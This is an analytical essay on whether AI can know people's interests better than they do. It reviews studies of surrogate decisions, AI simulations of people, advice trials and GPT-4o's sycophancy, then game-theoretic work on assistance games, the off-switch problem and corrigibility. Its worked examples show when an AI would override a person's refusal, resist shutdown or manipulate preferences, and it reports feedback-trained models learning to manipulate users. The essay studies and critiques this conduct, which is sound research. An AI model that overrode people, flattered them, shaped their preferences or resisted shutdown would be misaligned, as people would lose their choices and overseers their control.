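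Even 68% may overstate how well relatives know the individual patient, because many people want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 pairs of patients and relatives on what to do after a stroke. Relatives were right 96% of the time about whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger could have beaten the relatives by always answering yes. Patients were divided much more evenly on whether to join a certain kind of experimental trial, and on that question the relatives did no better than chance.

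Shalowitz and colleagues tried a similar rule on a wider range of cases. The rule uses only the patient's diagnosis and prognosis. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the cases where they could compare the rule with relatives' predictions, it was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Both figures are above 68% because these cases were easier than average.

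A better rule could take account of who the patient is. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler to use large surveys to predict a patient's choice from details such as age, education and religion. Critics object that the decision should reflect the patient's own values rather than what similar people usually want. Earp and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, try to meet this objection by training a language model on the patient's own writing and other personal data. A model trained on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work had already answered new questions convincingly in his style, but predicting whether he would have wanted a ventilator is much harder.

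Earp and colleagues knew of no one who had built or tested a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) for medical choices, apart from a few informal experiments of their own. Two years later, their reply to critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, still described the system as "envisioned". So the philosophical argument is far more developed than the evidence. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* calls for an entirely different AI tool.

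### AI simulations of individual people

Researchers have gone further with survey questions, where answers are much easier to check. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and opinions, and each person also filled in surveys. The researchers gave this material to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The figures below come from the paper's November 2026 revision.

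| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, sex, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same, using a model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

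Predictions based on demographic facts were almost no more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Together, the interview and surveys closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of that guess and how consistently people repeated their own answers. They also improved predictions of personality.

Adding interviews and surveys to simulations of people didn't improve predictions of what those people did with real money. Participants played five games in which they could share money, trust a stranger or cooperate, and the simulations with interviews and surveys predicted their choices slightly less accurately than those with demographic facts alone. The simulated people played more like the rational, self-interested people in economics textbooks than the real participants did. An AI acting on someone's behalf may therefore not be able to infer how much they would give up for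 fairness from what they say about it in an interview.

Other researchers have had similar results with more people. The widely used Twin-2K-500 dataset covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that simulations of these people predict their answers with 71.7% accuracy and reproduce about half of the psychological effects tested. More information about a person doesn't always improve predictions. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a small model predicted people's responses to products correctly 57.3% of the time when given their full survey answers, and 62.3% of the time when given a representation that picked out the relevant answers and how they bore on the prediction.

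Some reports make these systems sound better than they are by dividing their accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports accuracy on Twin-2K-500 of about 72% before this division and 88% after it. By the same method, Park and colleagues' best simulation without special training would score 92%. But always guessing the most common answer would score 75% without any knowledge of the individual.

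### Predicted choices and actual interests

A perfect simulation of a person would reproduce that person's mistakes. If someone has never managed to save, the simulation should predict that he won't save next year either. Although that prediction would be very accurate, it would be a terrible guide to how he should manage his money.

Following the financial advice of current AI systems would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the optimum in standard economic models, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes simulations of people who followed AI advice throughout their lives. Most simulated users over 30 built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million, whereas about 40% of the people who wrote the questions put to the AI had less than $10,000 in savings.

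Most of those people would probably be better off with more savings. But that standard comes from the economic model, which may leave out something the person cares about. A woman who has no savings because she has been supporting her sick brother isn't making a mistake that a savings plan would correct. The AI also had trouble adjusting people's spending after a sudden change in income, when good advice would matter most.

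To show that an AI knows someone's interests, researchers would have to compare how that person's life goes with and without its advice. They can't do this for one person, because each person lives only one of those two lives. They can do it for groups with a randomised trial, by giving the advice to some people at random and comparing how their lives go with the lives of the rest.

### Trials of AI advice

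*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The institute recruited 2,302 people to match the British population. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had also received some suggestions.

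People who discussed a problem got no measurable benefit from the advice compared with people who chatted about hobbies. They felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported higher well-being than those who didn't, but this was equally true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

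Giving the model personal information raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People who received tailored advice had slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than those who received general advice, though no higher than the control group. People weren't noticeably more cautious when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed advice even when it was hard to reverse or had serious consequences. The researchers flagged only 0.09% of the model's messages as potentially harmful, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

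This trial tested a single conversation and relied on people to report whether they had followed the advice. It compared one use of a chatbot with another, so it can't show whether the advice was better or worse than a friend's, or than no advice.

Longer contact seems to make people more receptive to advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI every day for five days. Some used versions that had information about them from a survey or earlier conversations. On the first day, people were less willing to take advice from these versions than from one without personal information, possibly because they found the familiarity presumptuous. Willingness rose in every group over the five days, as did people's ratings of the AI's competence. The ratings show that people came to trust the AI more, but they don't measure whether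 anyone's relationships improved.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an experiment on a decision much like the violinist's. Participants, first students and then a national sample, spent four days doing exercises about their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. A similar loss of commitment might save the violinist from a mistake or lead him to give up a life he would have loved. On Ruth Chang's view, he could also lose a commitment that would have made the orchestra better for him. We can't tell these outcomes apart by measuring commitment.

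AI tools designed for a specific problem have produced some small benefits. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot that helped them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. A month later, their distress had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a well-being app with students at several universities and found that it helped them maintain positive feelings such as calm. In both cases, the designers had already decided what would count as an improvement, and choosing a goal like recovery from a breakup doesn't require a deep theory of well-being.

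An AI that checks only whether it answered each question well can also miss effects on people that no single conversation would reveal. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and others for a day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group saw more people in person and became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical variation between people). The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The two-week group's mood and general well-being didn't change significantly. Some of them had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

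### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them, is easy to mistake for benevolence because a sycophantic AI and a benevolent one often give the same answer. If a violinist plays beautifully and asks whether he played well, both will say yes. They differ when the truth is unwelcome. Suppose he tells the AI on Monday that he will join an orchestra, then on Tuesday, after talking with his father, that he will study medicine instead. A sycophantic AI praises both decisions. A benevolent one gives the same forecast of how each career would suit him on both days, unless it has learned something from the talk.

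Companies can train an AI to be sycophantic without meaning to. They often ask users to rate answers and then train the model to give answers that get higher ratings. Suppose that in 80% of conversations the truth is what the user hopes to hear, and that users approve of answers at the following rates (the numbers are invented):

| Type of AI | Approval when the truth is welcome | Approval when it is unwelcome | Overall approval |
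|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Sycophantic | 70% | 65% | 69% |

The company sees approval rise by five points and may conclude that the model has become more helpful. The two models behave identically in four conversations out of five, so someone who quickly checks their answers could easily miss the difference.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy under control. The new model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was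 "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, then began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at the time, and has since promised to add one. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice people soon regret, such as encouragement to send a furious email. It would help less if flattery keeps someone satisfied for years, or if people never find out what better advice would have done for them.

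The problem continued after that update. In March 2026, Stanford University (2026) reported a study in *Science* that found chatbots often supported users in personal disputes, even when those users described harmful or illegal behaviour. People who received this advice became more convinced they were right and less empathetic towards others, but they still preferred the agreeable AI. The lead researcher, Myra Cheng, says in HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) that, by default, AI advice doesn't tell people they are wrong. Akbulut and colleagues cite another study by Cheng's team, which found that several models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from ordinary people.

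Expert judges can prefer a sycophantic model too. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked AI advice above the most popular human answers on Reddit, including for effectiveness and warmth. They also rated GPT-4o above its successor, GPT-5, on every measure except sycophancy. So some of what experts admire in an answer may be hard to separate from flattery.

Preferences are also unreliable evidence because using an AI can change them. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a person, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support as better than a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had first preferred. In a separate 28-day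 study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI every day, and when the conversations turned personal, their preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans. Someone who measured the AI's benefit by how many people came back would count this shift as a success whether or not it had done them any good.

### What this means for a much more capable AI

A superintelligence could make mistakes and still judge people's interests better than the people who now do it for them. Relatives who love a patient are wrong about a third of the time when they predict which treatment the patient would want, and a simple rule can match their accuracy. An AI could have a much lower error rate than relatives and still make a great many mistakes, because it would be advising millions of people.

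A superintelligence might predict people's answers better than their own earlier answers do. Suppose a woman's answer to a question varies at random, and she says yes on 80% of days. Her answers on two different days will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but someone who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time. If all of Park and colleagues' questions had been yes-or-no questions, and people had wavered equally on all of them, their 79.5% consistency would mean that the best possible predictions were right about 88% of the time. Greater intelligence couldn't remove the remaining errors if the wavering was random.

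The trials are a poor guide to how much good a superintelligence's advice could do. Several used GPT-4o, which is far behind the best models of late 2026, and most tracked people for a month or less, while the violinist's forecast covers fourteen years. A much better adviser might help people a great deal where a 20-minute chat with GPT-4o did not. The trials seem a better guide to whether people would follow the advice. Most people in Luettgau and colleagues' trial followed advice that brought them no measurable benefit, so people following a superintelligence's advice wouldn't show that it was good for them.

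Greater capability alone also wouldn't cure sycophancy. GPT-4o flattered people because its training had rewarded answers that people liked, not because it lacked ability. A more capable AI with the same incentive could foresee in detail that the violinist would regret joining the orchestra and still congratulate him on joining. It would also be better at working out what each person wanted to hear and at making it sound like honest advice.

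## What a better-informed assistant does when people say no

An AI that companies train to win approval learns to tell people what they want to hear. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, instead proposes an AI whose only aim is to get people what they actually want, and which starts out unsure what that is. If the violinist tells such an AI not to send a letter, it learns that sending it is probably bad for him, which gives the AI its own reason to stop. That reason weakens as the AI becomes more certain that it knows better than he does.

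### Assistance games

Researchers call this design an assistance game. A person and an AI each choose actions and receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what the payoff depends on. The idea grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers which goals would explain a person's behaviour. In an assistance game, the person also knows that the AI is learning and can act in ways that teach it.

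Teaching helps because behaviour is ambiguous. Suppose a guest chooses a vegetarian dish over a meat dish. A vegetarian would always do this, and someone who likes both equally would do it half the time. If the AI initially thought she was equally likely to be either, it can now be only two-thirds sure that she is a vegetarian. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a limit like this on the AI's certainty appears whenever the best actions for one goal are also among the best actions for another. A guest who knew the AI was watching could push the meat dish away to show that she doesn't want it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn to work together over many rounds.

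People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that watches such a person. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the person's goals and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Many of a 26-year-old's choices are experiments, and an AI that treated each one as a settled preference would misunderstand him.

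*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a "utility function", a single consistent ranking of outcomes for the AI to estimate. If some values can't be measured against each other, as Isaiah Berlin thought, no such ranking exists. An AI could be very unsure which ranking the violinist has without ever considering that he might not have one. Ruth Chang's view that two careers can be "on a par" raises the same difficulty.

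### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI of this kind would let people switch it off. Almost any goal gives an AI some reason to resist because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the game, an AI considering an action can take it at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off.

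If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their approval is never worse than the other options. They approve good actions, which the AI would have taken anyway, and block bad ones, which would have caused harm the AI didn't intend. Even an AI that is 99% confident an action is good should wait, since asking has no downside in the model and might prevent a mistake.

This result depends on the person's decision containing information. If the person pressed the switch at random, the AI would learn nothing from it. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

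Most people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and a toddler. If the AI's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it prefers to wait when

*σ² × r > |μ| × c*

Here *r* is how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's real value, and *c* is the chance that the person will overrule the AI's best guess. The AI has more reason to wait if it is more uncertain or if the person's judgement is better. A superintelligence would have little uncertainty on many subjects, and most adults' judgement might be about as little use to it as the toddler's is to the car.

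### A worked example

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people err mainly when little is at stake, an assumption that *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxed. Suppose instead that a person judges wrongly 20% of the time, however much is at stake. An action is worth +10 to this person with probability *p* and −20 otherwise, and doing nothing is worth 0 (the numbers are invented). The person approves 80% of good actions and mistakenly lets through 20% of bad ones, so

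*value of acting = 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20*

*value of asking = 0.8 × 10p − 0.2 × 20(1 − p) = 12p − 4*

The AI asks when *p* is below about 0.89 and overrides the person when *p* is higher. At *p* = 0.6, for example, asking is worth 3.2 and acting is worth −2. At *p* = 0.98, asking is worth 7.76 and acting is worth 9.4.

The same threshold determines whether the AI has an incentive to obey a "no". If it starts out 98% sure that the action is good and the person refuses, its confidence should fall only to about 92%, because the person has most likely made a mistake. Acting still looks well worthwhile, and since the AI would ignore a refusal, it gains nothing by asking. If it starts out 60% sure, a refusal lowers its confidence to 27%, and it should stop.

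The worse a person's judgement, the smaller the range in which the AI asks:

| How often the person is wrong | The AI does nothing if *p* is below | The AI acts without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In an earlier example, the violinist was right 70% of the time and the AI 95%. With the payoffs used here, the AI would override him whenever it was more than about 82% sure he would regret joining the orchestra. If it were 80% sure, it would narrowly leave the decision to him, but if it were 95% sure, it would keep him out.

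All of this assumes that the AI's *p* is accurate. Suppose the AI believes *p* is 0.98 when it is really 0.6. It overrides the person, expecting a gain of 9.4, but the average result is −2, whereas asking would have yielded 3.2. This is epistemic overreach, which is acting on a claim to know someone's good that goes beyond the evidence. The AI means well and reasons correctly from its belief. A little overconfidence does no harm here, since an AI that claims 98% and is right 90% of the time still does slightly better by overriding. But if it is right less than 89% of the time, overriding leaves people worse off on average than asking would, even though the AI still estimates that it is helping them.

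### When disobedience helps

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with robots that infer what their owner wants and do whatever seems best. A blindly obedient robot can never do better than its owner's judgement. If the owner sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot with an accurate model of the owner can do better by disobeying some of them. With enough experience, it follows only the orders that are best. Erratic owners eventually gain the most from such a robot, though it learns more slowly from their orders.

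The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the owner cares about. In simulations, robots with such gaps disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still did better than the blindly obedient one.

Suppose an AI's model of the violinist covers income, health and family but leaves out music. Whenever he stays up late to practise, the AI concludes that he is losing sleep for nothing and lowers its estimate of his judgement. As the table shows, that lower estimate makes it more likely to overrule him when he objects. The gap in its model therefore causes both the mistake about his interests and the AI's greater readiness to dismiss his objections.

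Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether each one would make sense under some set of preferences its model allows. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this reduced the damage from missing features and did no harm when the model was complete. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience in the meantime.

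### When the AI's values contain a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that one programming error can remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. In his example, a risky action gains 2 points or loses 50 with equal probability, and a safe action gains 1. One AI in ten has a wrong sign in its goal, so it counts the possible loss as a large gain. It carries on when its owner tells it to shut down, because both possible outcomes of the risky action look good to it. Even if the other nine AIs always do the best thing, the average result across all ten is a loss of about 1 point.

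If programmers hard-code the AI to shut down on command, a cautious owner can raise the average to +0.9. But this works only if the AI can't avoid situations where the command applies, and a faulty AI has a reason to avoid them.

People want an off switch mainly for cases where something has gone wrong with the AI. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI has a reason to accept the switch if it has the right kind of uncertainty about the right goal. Carey's example shows that this offers little protection when the goal itself is mistaken.

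### Fully updated deference

Even an AI without such a mistake might defer only temporarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, the person's decision is the AI's only source of information about what is good. An AI with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

In the worked example, asking is worth 3.2 when *p* is 0.6. If the AI could find out for certain whether the action was good, it would act only when the action was good, which is worth 6 on average. Ignoring the time and resources research takes, the AI would even prefer its own imperfect research to the person's verdict if the research was wrong less than 20% of the time. A superintelligence's research would often be that accurate.

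Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The LessWrong page *updated deference* explains that people would like the AI to accept shutdown because they know something about its ideal goal that it doesn't. But the AI would do better to learn what they know and then continue without them. If it can foresee learning this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

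This would be less alarming if the AI were certain to learn what people really want. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It doesn't know the colour, so it needs people to tell it. Once they say "red", it kills them and makes red paperclips. A less violent AI might be unsure which branch of medicine would suit the violinist and consult him carefully, but never doubt that he should be a doctor.

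Russell replied that an AI could end up certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start. If its final estimate were slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. He also argued that an AI would need permission to keep observing unless it was sure observing was harmless.

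Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule people now know how to state would lead to a goal far from human values. If someone found the right rule, the resulting AI would be safe to leave in charge, but it still wouldn't let anyone edit the rule.

Astral Codex Ten says the crux is whether the AI's model of what people want could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. This is at least possible, since Carey's AI with the wrong sign has such a model. Russell is right that an AI would be much safer if the true goal were among the goals it considered possible from the start, but designers would need a way to know they had included it. Even if all goes well, this kind of deference fades as the AI comes to understand people better.

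### Knowledge the AI can't share

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which one the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

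| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and approve when she has the new one, which gives an average result of 1. They do better if the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The user can then infer that any code the AI asks about is new-system code, and the average rises to 1.75. Even though the user is perfectly rational and the AI wants exactly what she wants, the AI sometimes acts without permission under the best arrangement.

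If the AI could tell her which code it had, she could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI able to communicate everything it observes can always leave the decision to a rational person without lowering the average payoff. This is good news for anyone who wants a superintelligent assistant to explain and then defer. They also prove that an AI that already knows everything the person knows never needs to ask.

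A superintelligence could rarely explain everything, because a person can take in only so much. Partial explanations don't reliably help. In one of Garber and colleagues' constructions, letting the AI send one more possible message switches it from always deferring to almost never deferring. More information can also lead a person to worse decisions if she doesn't consider what the AI's question implies, so an AI that shared her goals could have a reason to keep her less informed.

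These results describe what maximises a payoff, and Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff may not include everything people care about. If the violinist values making his own decisions and the model leaves this out, the "optimal" AI will take that away from him without counting it as a loss.

### Keeping the AI uncertain

One remedy is to stop the AI from becoming confident enough to override people. If its *p* in the worked example were capped at 0.85, it would always ask or do nothing. But when the true figure is 0.98, asking loses 1.64 points on average, mostly because people refuse things that would have been good for them.

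Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that loses more value when it has many options to choose from, as a superintelligence usually would. The extra uncertainty would also make the AI a worse adviser, because the violinist would hear "85%" when the evidence supported 98%.

Permanent uncertainty may not even produce deference. As *updated deference* points out, an AI that expects to learn nothing more about its goal will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, and so behave like an AI with a fixed goal. An AI that expects to learn more from people's behaviour has a reason to study them, and studying them eventually removes the uncertainty.

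### Making deference valuable in itself

Designers could instead give the AI a reason to defer that doesn't depend on who is right. In the worked example, overriding never beats asking by more than 2 points, so an AI that counted each override as a loss of 3 points would always ask. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an AI that cared about respecting human preferences would already have such a reason, because it would see a difference between staying on when nobody had objected and staying on after someone had asked it to stop.

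A fixed penalty protects people only when the stakes are low. If every payoff in the example were 1,000 times larger, overriding could gain up to 2,000 points, and a penalty of 3 would make almost no difference. Such an AI would respect the violinist's minor choices, such as which socks to wear, more reliably than major ones, such as his career. If the penalty applied only when someone had said no, the AI would also have a reason to keep people from getting the chance to object.

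*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Paul Christiano's more hopeful argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance in training could make deference stable. This is plausible, but training for approval produced sycophancy when developers had hoped for helpfulness. Developers would therefore need to check what the AI had learned.

### Putting fixed limits on the AI

The strongest remedy is to rank deference above everything else. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an AI a small set of built-in values that take priority over its task. He proves that in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, this makes the AI corrigible, meaning that it lets the people responsible for it correct it, shut it down or change its aims. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes an emergency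 stop whose value doesn't depend on the task. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on oversight have a similar purpose, but they are written guidance without mathematical guarantees.

These limits don't require the AI to be uncertain about what people want, and neither does the model of supervision in *The Oversight Game* (2025). *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. The paper also points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve human interests, and that building such an AI is an unsolved problem.

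The obvious drawback is that the AI has to give way even when the person is badly wrong, as with the woman who refuses a cancer operation. A strict ranking can also distort the AI's behaviour, because any improvement in the top value, however small, outweighs everything below it. An AI that ranked a working off switch first might keep checking the switch and never cure anyone.

Carey also found problems with less absolute designs. If the AI gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly equals what it would have gained by continuing, a trivial advantage, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, can determine what it does. He would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify and that the AI has no reason to remove.

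A fixed limit is easiest to justify for decisions like the violinist's, where the person who says no would suffer most of the harm if they were wrong, and hardest to justify when one person's refusal could kill thousands of others.

### Preferences the AI can change

An AI can obey every refusal and still get its way if it can influence what people say. Suppose the AI in the worked example can persuade the person to approve anything. Asking then has the same result as acting without asking, which at *p* = 0.6 is −2 instead of 3.2.

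Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a takeaway. It isn't obvious which request the AI should follow. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, it may learn that easing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would then be truly satisfied with a life that would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

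In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if he saw some. Based on what he wants at the time, he would rate the first exposure at −100 points and each later one at +100. An AI that maximises the total of those ratings over three or more steps will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Having the AI plan fewer steps ahead would protect Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which pleases people immediately and disappoints them later.

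Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change:

| What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the person then sees it | It makes people easier to satisfy |
| Approval at the end, looking back | It can manipulate people as long as they end up approving |
| What the person wanted at the start | It holds people to old preferences, even if this makes them miserable |
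| What the person would have come to want without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences further |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences | It may do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction from the next step only | It is less capable and can still manipulate people |
| What one "correct" version of the person wants | Somebody has to choose that version |
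| Benefits that every version of the person prefers to having no AI | It may find nothing it can do |

The third objective, which sounds the most respectful, fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. The last objective is the safest, but it would often stop the AI from helping with the violinist's career, because the musician and the doctor he might become could disagree about nearly everything. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept an AI that does very little or make a value judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would.

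There is some evidence that real systems influence people in these ways. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models could learn to manipulate users who rewarded it, even when such users were a very small minority. An AI can also influence people without intending to. In the 28-day study described earlier, Shi and colleagues found that the share of people who would rather discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned to personal conversations, while it went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those assigned to other topics.

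*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast an AI may shift people's preferences, compared with how they would have changed without it. Systems with more influence would face stricter requirements. This would restrain manipulation, but the comparison is a poor guide when someone is becoming addicted, because their preferences would get worse without the AI. Designers would still have to decide which changes count as improvements.

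## Could people tell that it was right, and could they take power back?

An AI that can change what people want can also win their approval without deserving it. But advocates of handing over power assume that people can make sure an AI is aligned first, and Scott Alexander makes this a condition of letting a godlike AI choose its own direction. It isn't obvious what evidence would be enough, because if the AI understands people's good better than they do, they are like beginners assessing an expert.

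### How a beginner can identify an expert

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who has to choose between two experts who disagree, and who knows too little about the subject to judge their claims directly. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use. Most of them become less useful when the expert is a superintelligence:

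| Evidence | With human experts | With a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One expert may answer every objection while the other can't | It might win the debate from either side |
| Agreement from other experts | Helps if they reached their views at least partly independently | The only comparable experts may be AIs with similar training |
| Ratings and credentials | Other experts have tested this one | People would be setting an exam in a subject the candidate knows better |
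| Interests and biases | A novice can often find out who pays the expert | Its aims are what people are trying to discover |
| Track record | A novice can check old answers once the truth becomes obvious | The same, but some answers never become obvious |

Testers' interests can also affect their conclusions. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI company that assesses its own model before selling it has a similar incentive to judge it favourably.

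Two equally capable AIs could argue opposite sides, which would restore the situation Goldman had in mind. This would help people learn more from the arguments if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. That is plausible for a claim about the violinist's tendons, but much less clear for a claim about how he should live.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is the prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 couldn't tell whether this was true, but anyone standing in Santa Fe on the day will be able to. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, people can conclude that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy themselves.

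### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose an AI has an excellent record, and a person must decide how far to defer to it. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons for or against a belief. This is meant to keep people from reintroducing their own mistakes, as is Joseph Raz's similar claim about orders. The rival "total evidence" view treats the verdict as one strong reason among others. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) applies both views to AI and defends the total evidence view.

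They disagree less than they seem to. In an earlier example, the AI was right 95% of the time, the violinist was right 70% of the time, and their mistakes were unrelated. He follows the AI whether he replaces his reasons with its verdict or weighs both, but his confidence should differ. If he replaces his reasons, he should be 95% confident in whatever the AI recommends. If he weighs both, he should be about 98% confident in it when he and the AI agree and 89% confident when they disagree.

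The difference matters when he has evidence the AI lacks. Suppose a conductor told him this morning, in confidence, that the medical school is about to close. On the total evidence view, he should take this into account or tell the AI and ask again. On the replacement view, he should set it aside unless he has reason to think the AI's authority doesn't cover this case.

Lange's rule is to defer to an AI that has proved reliable unless one of four things is true:

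- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that it plausibly hasn't considered.

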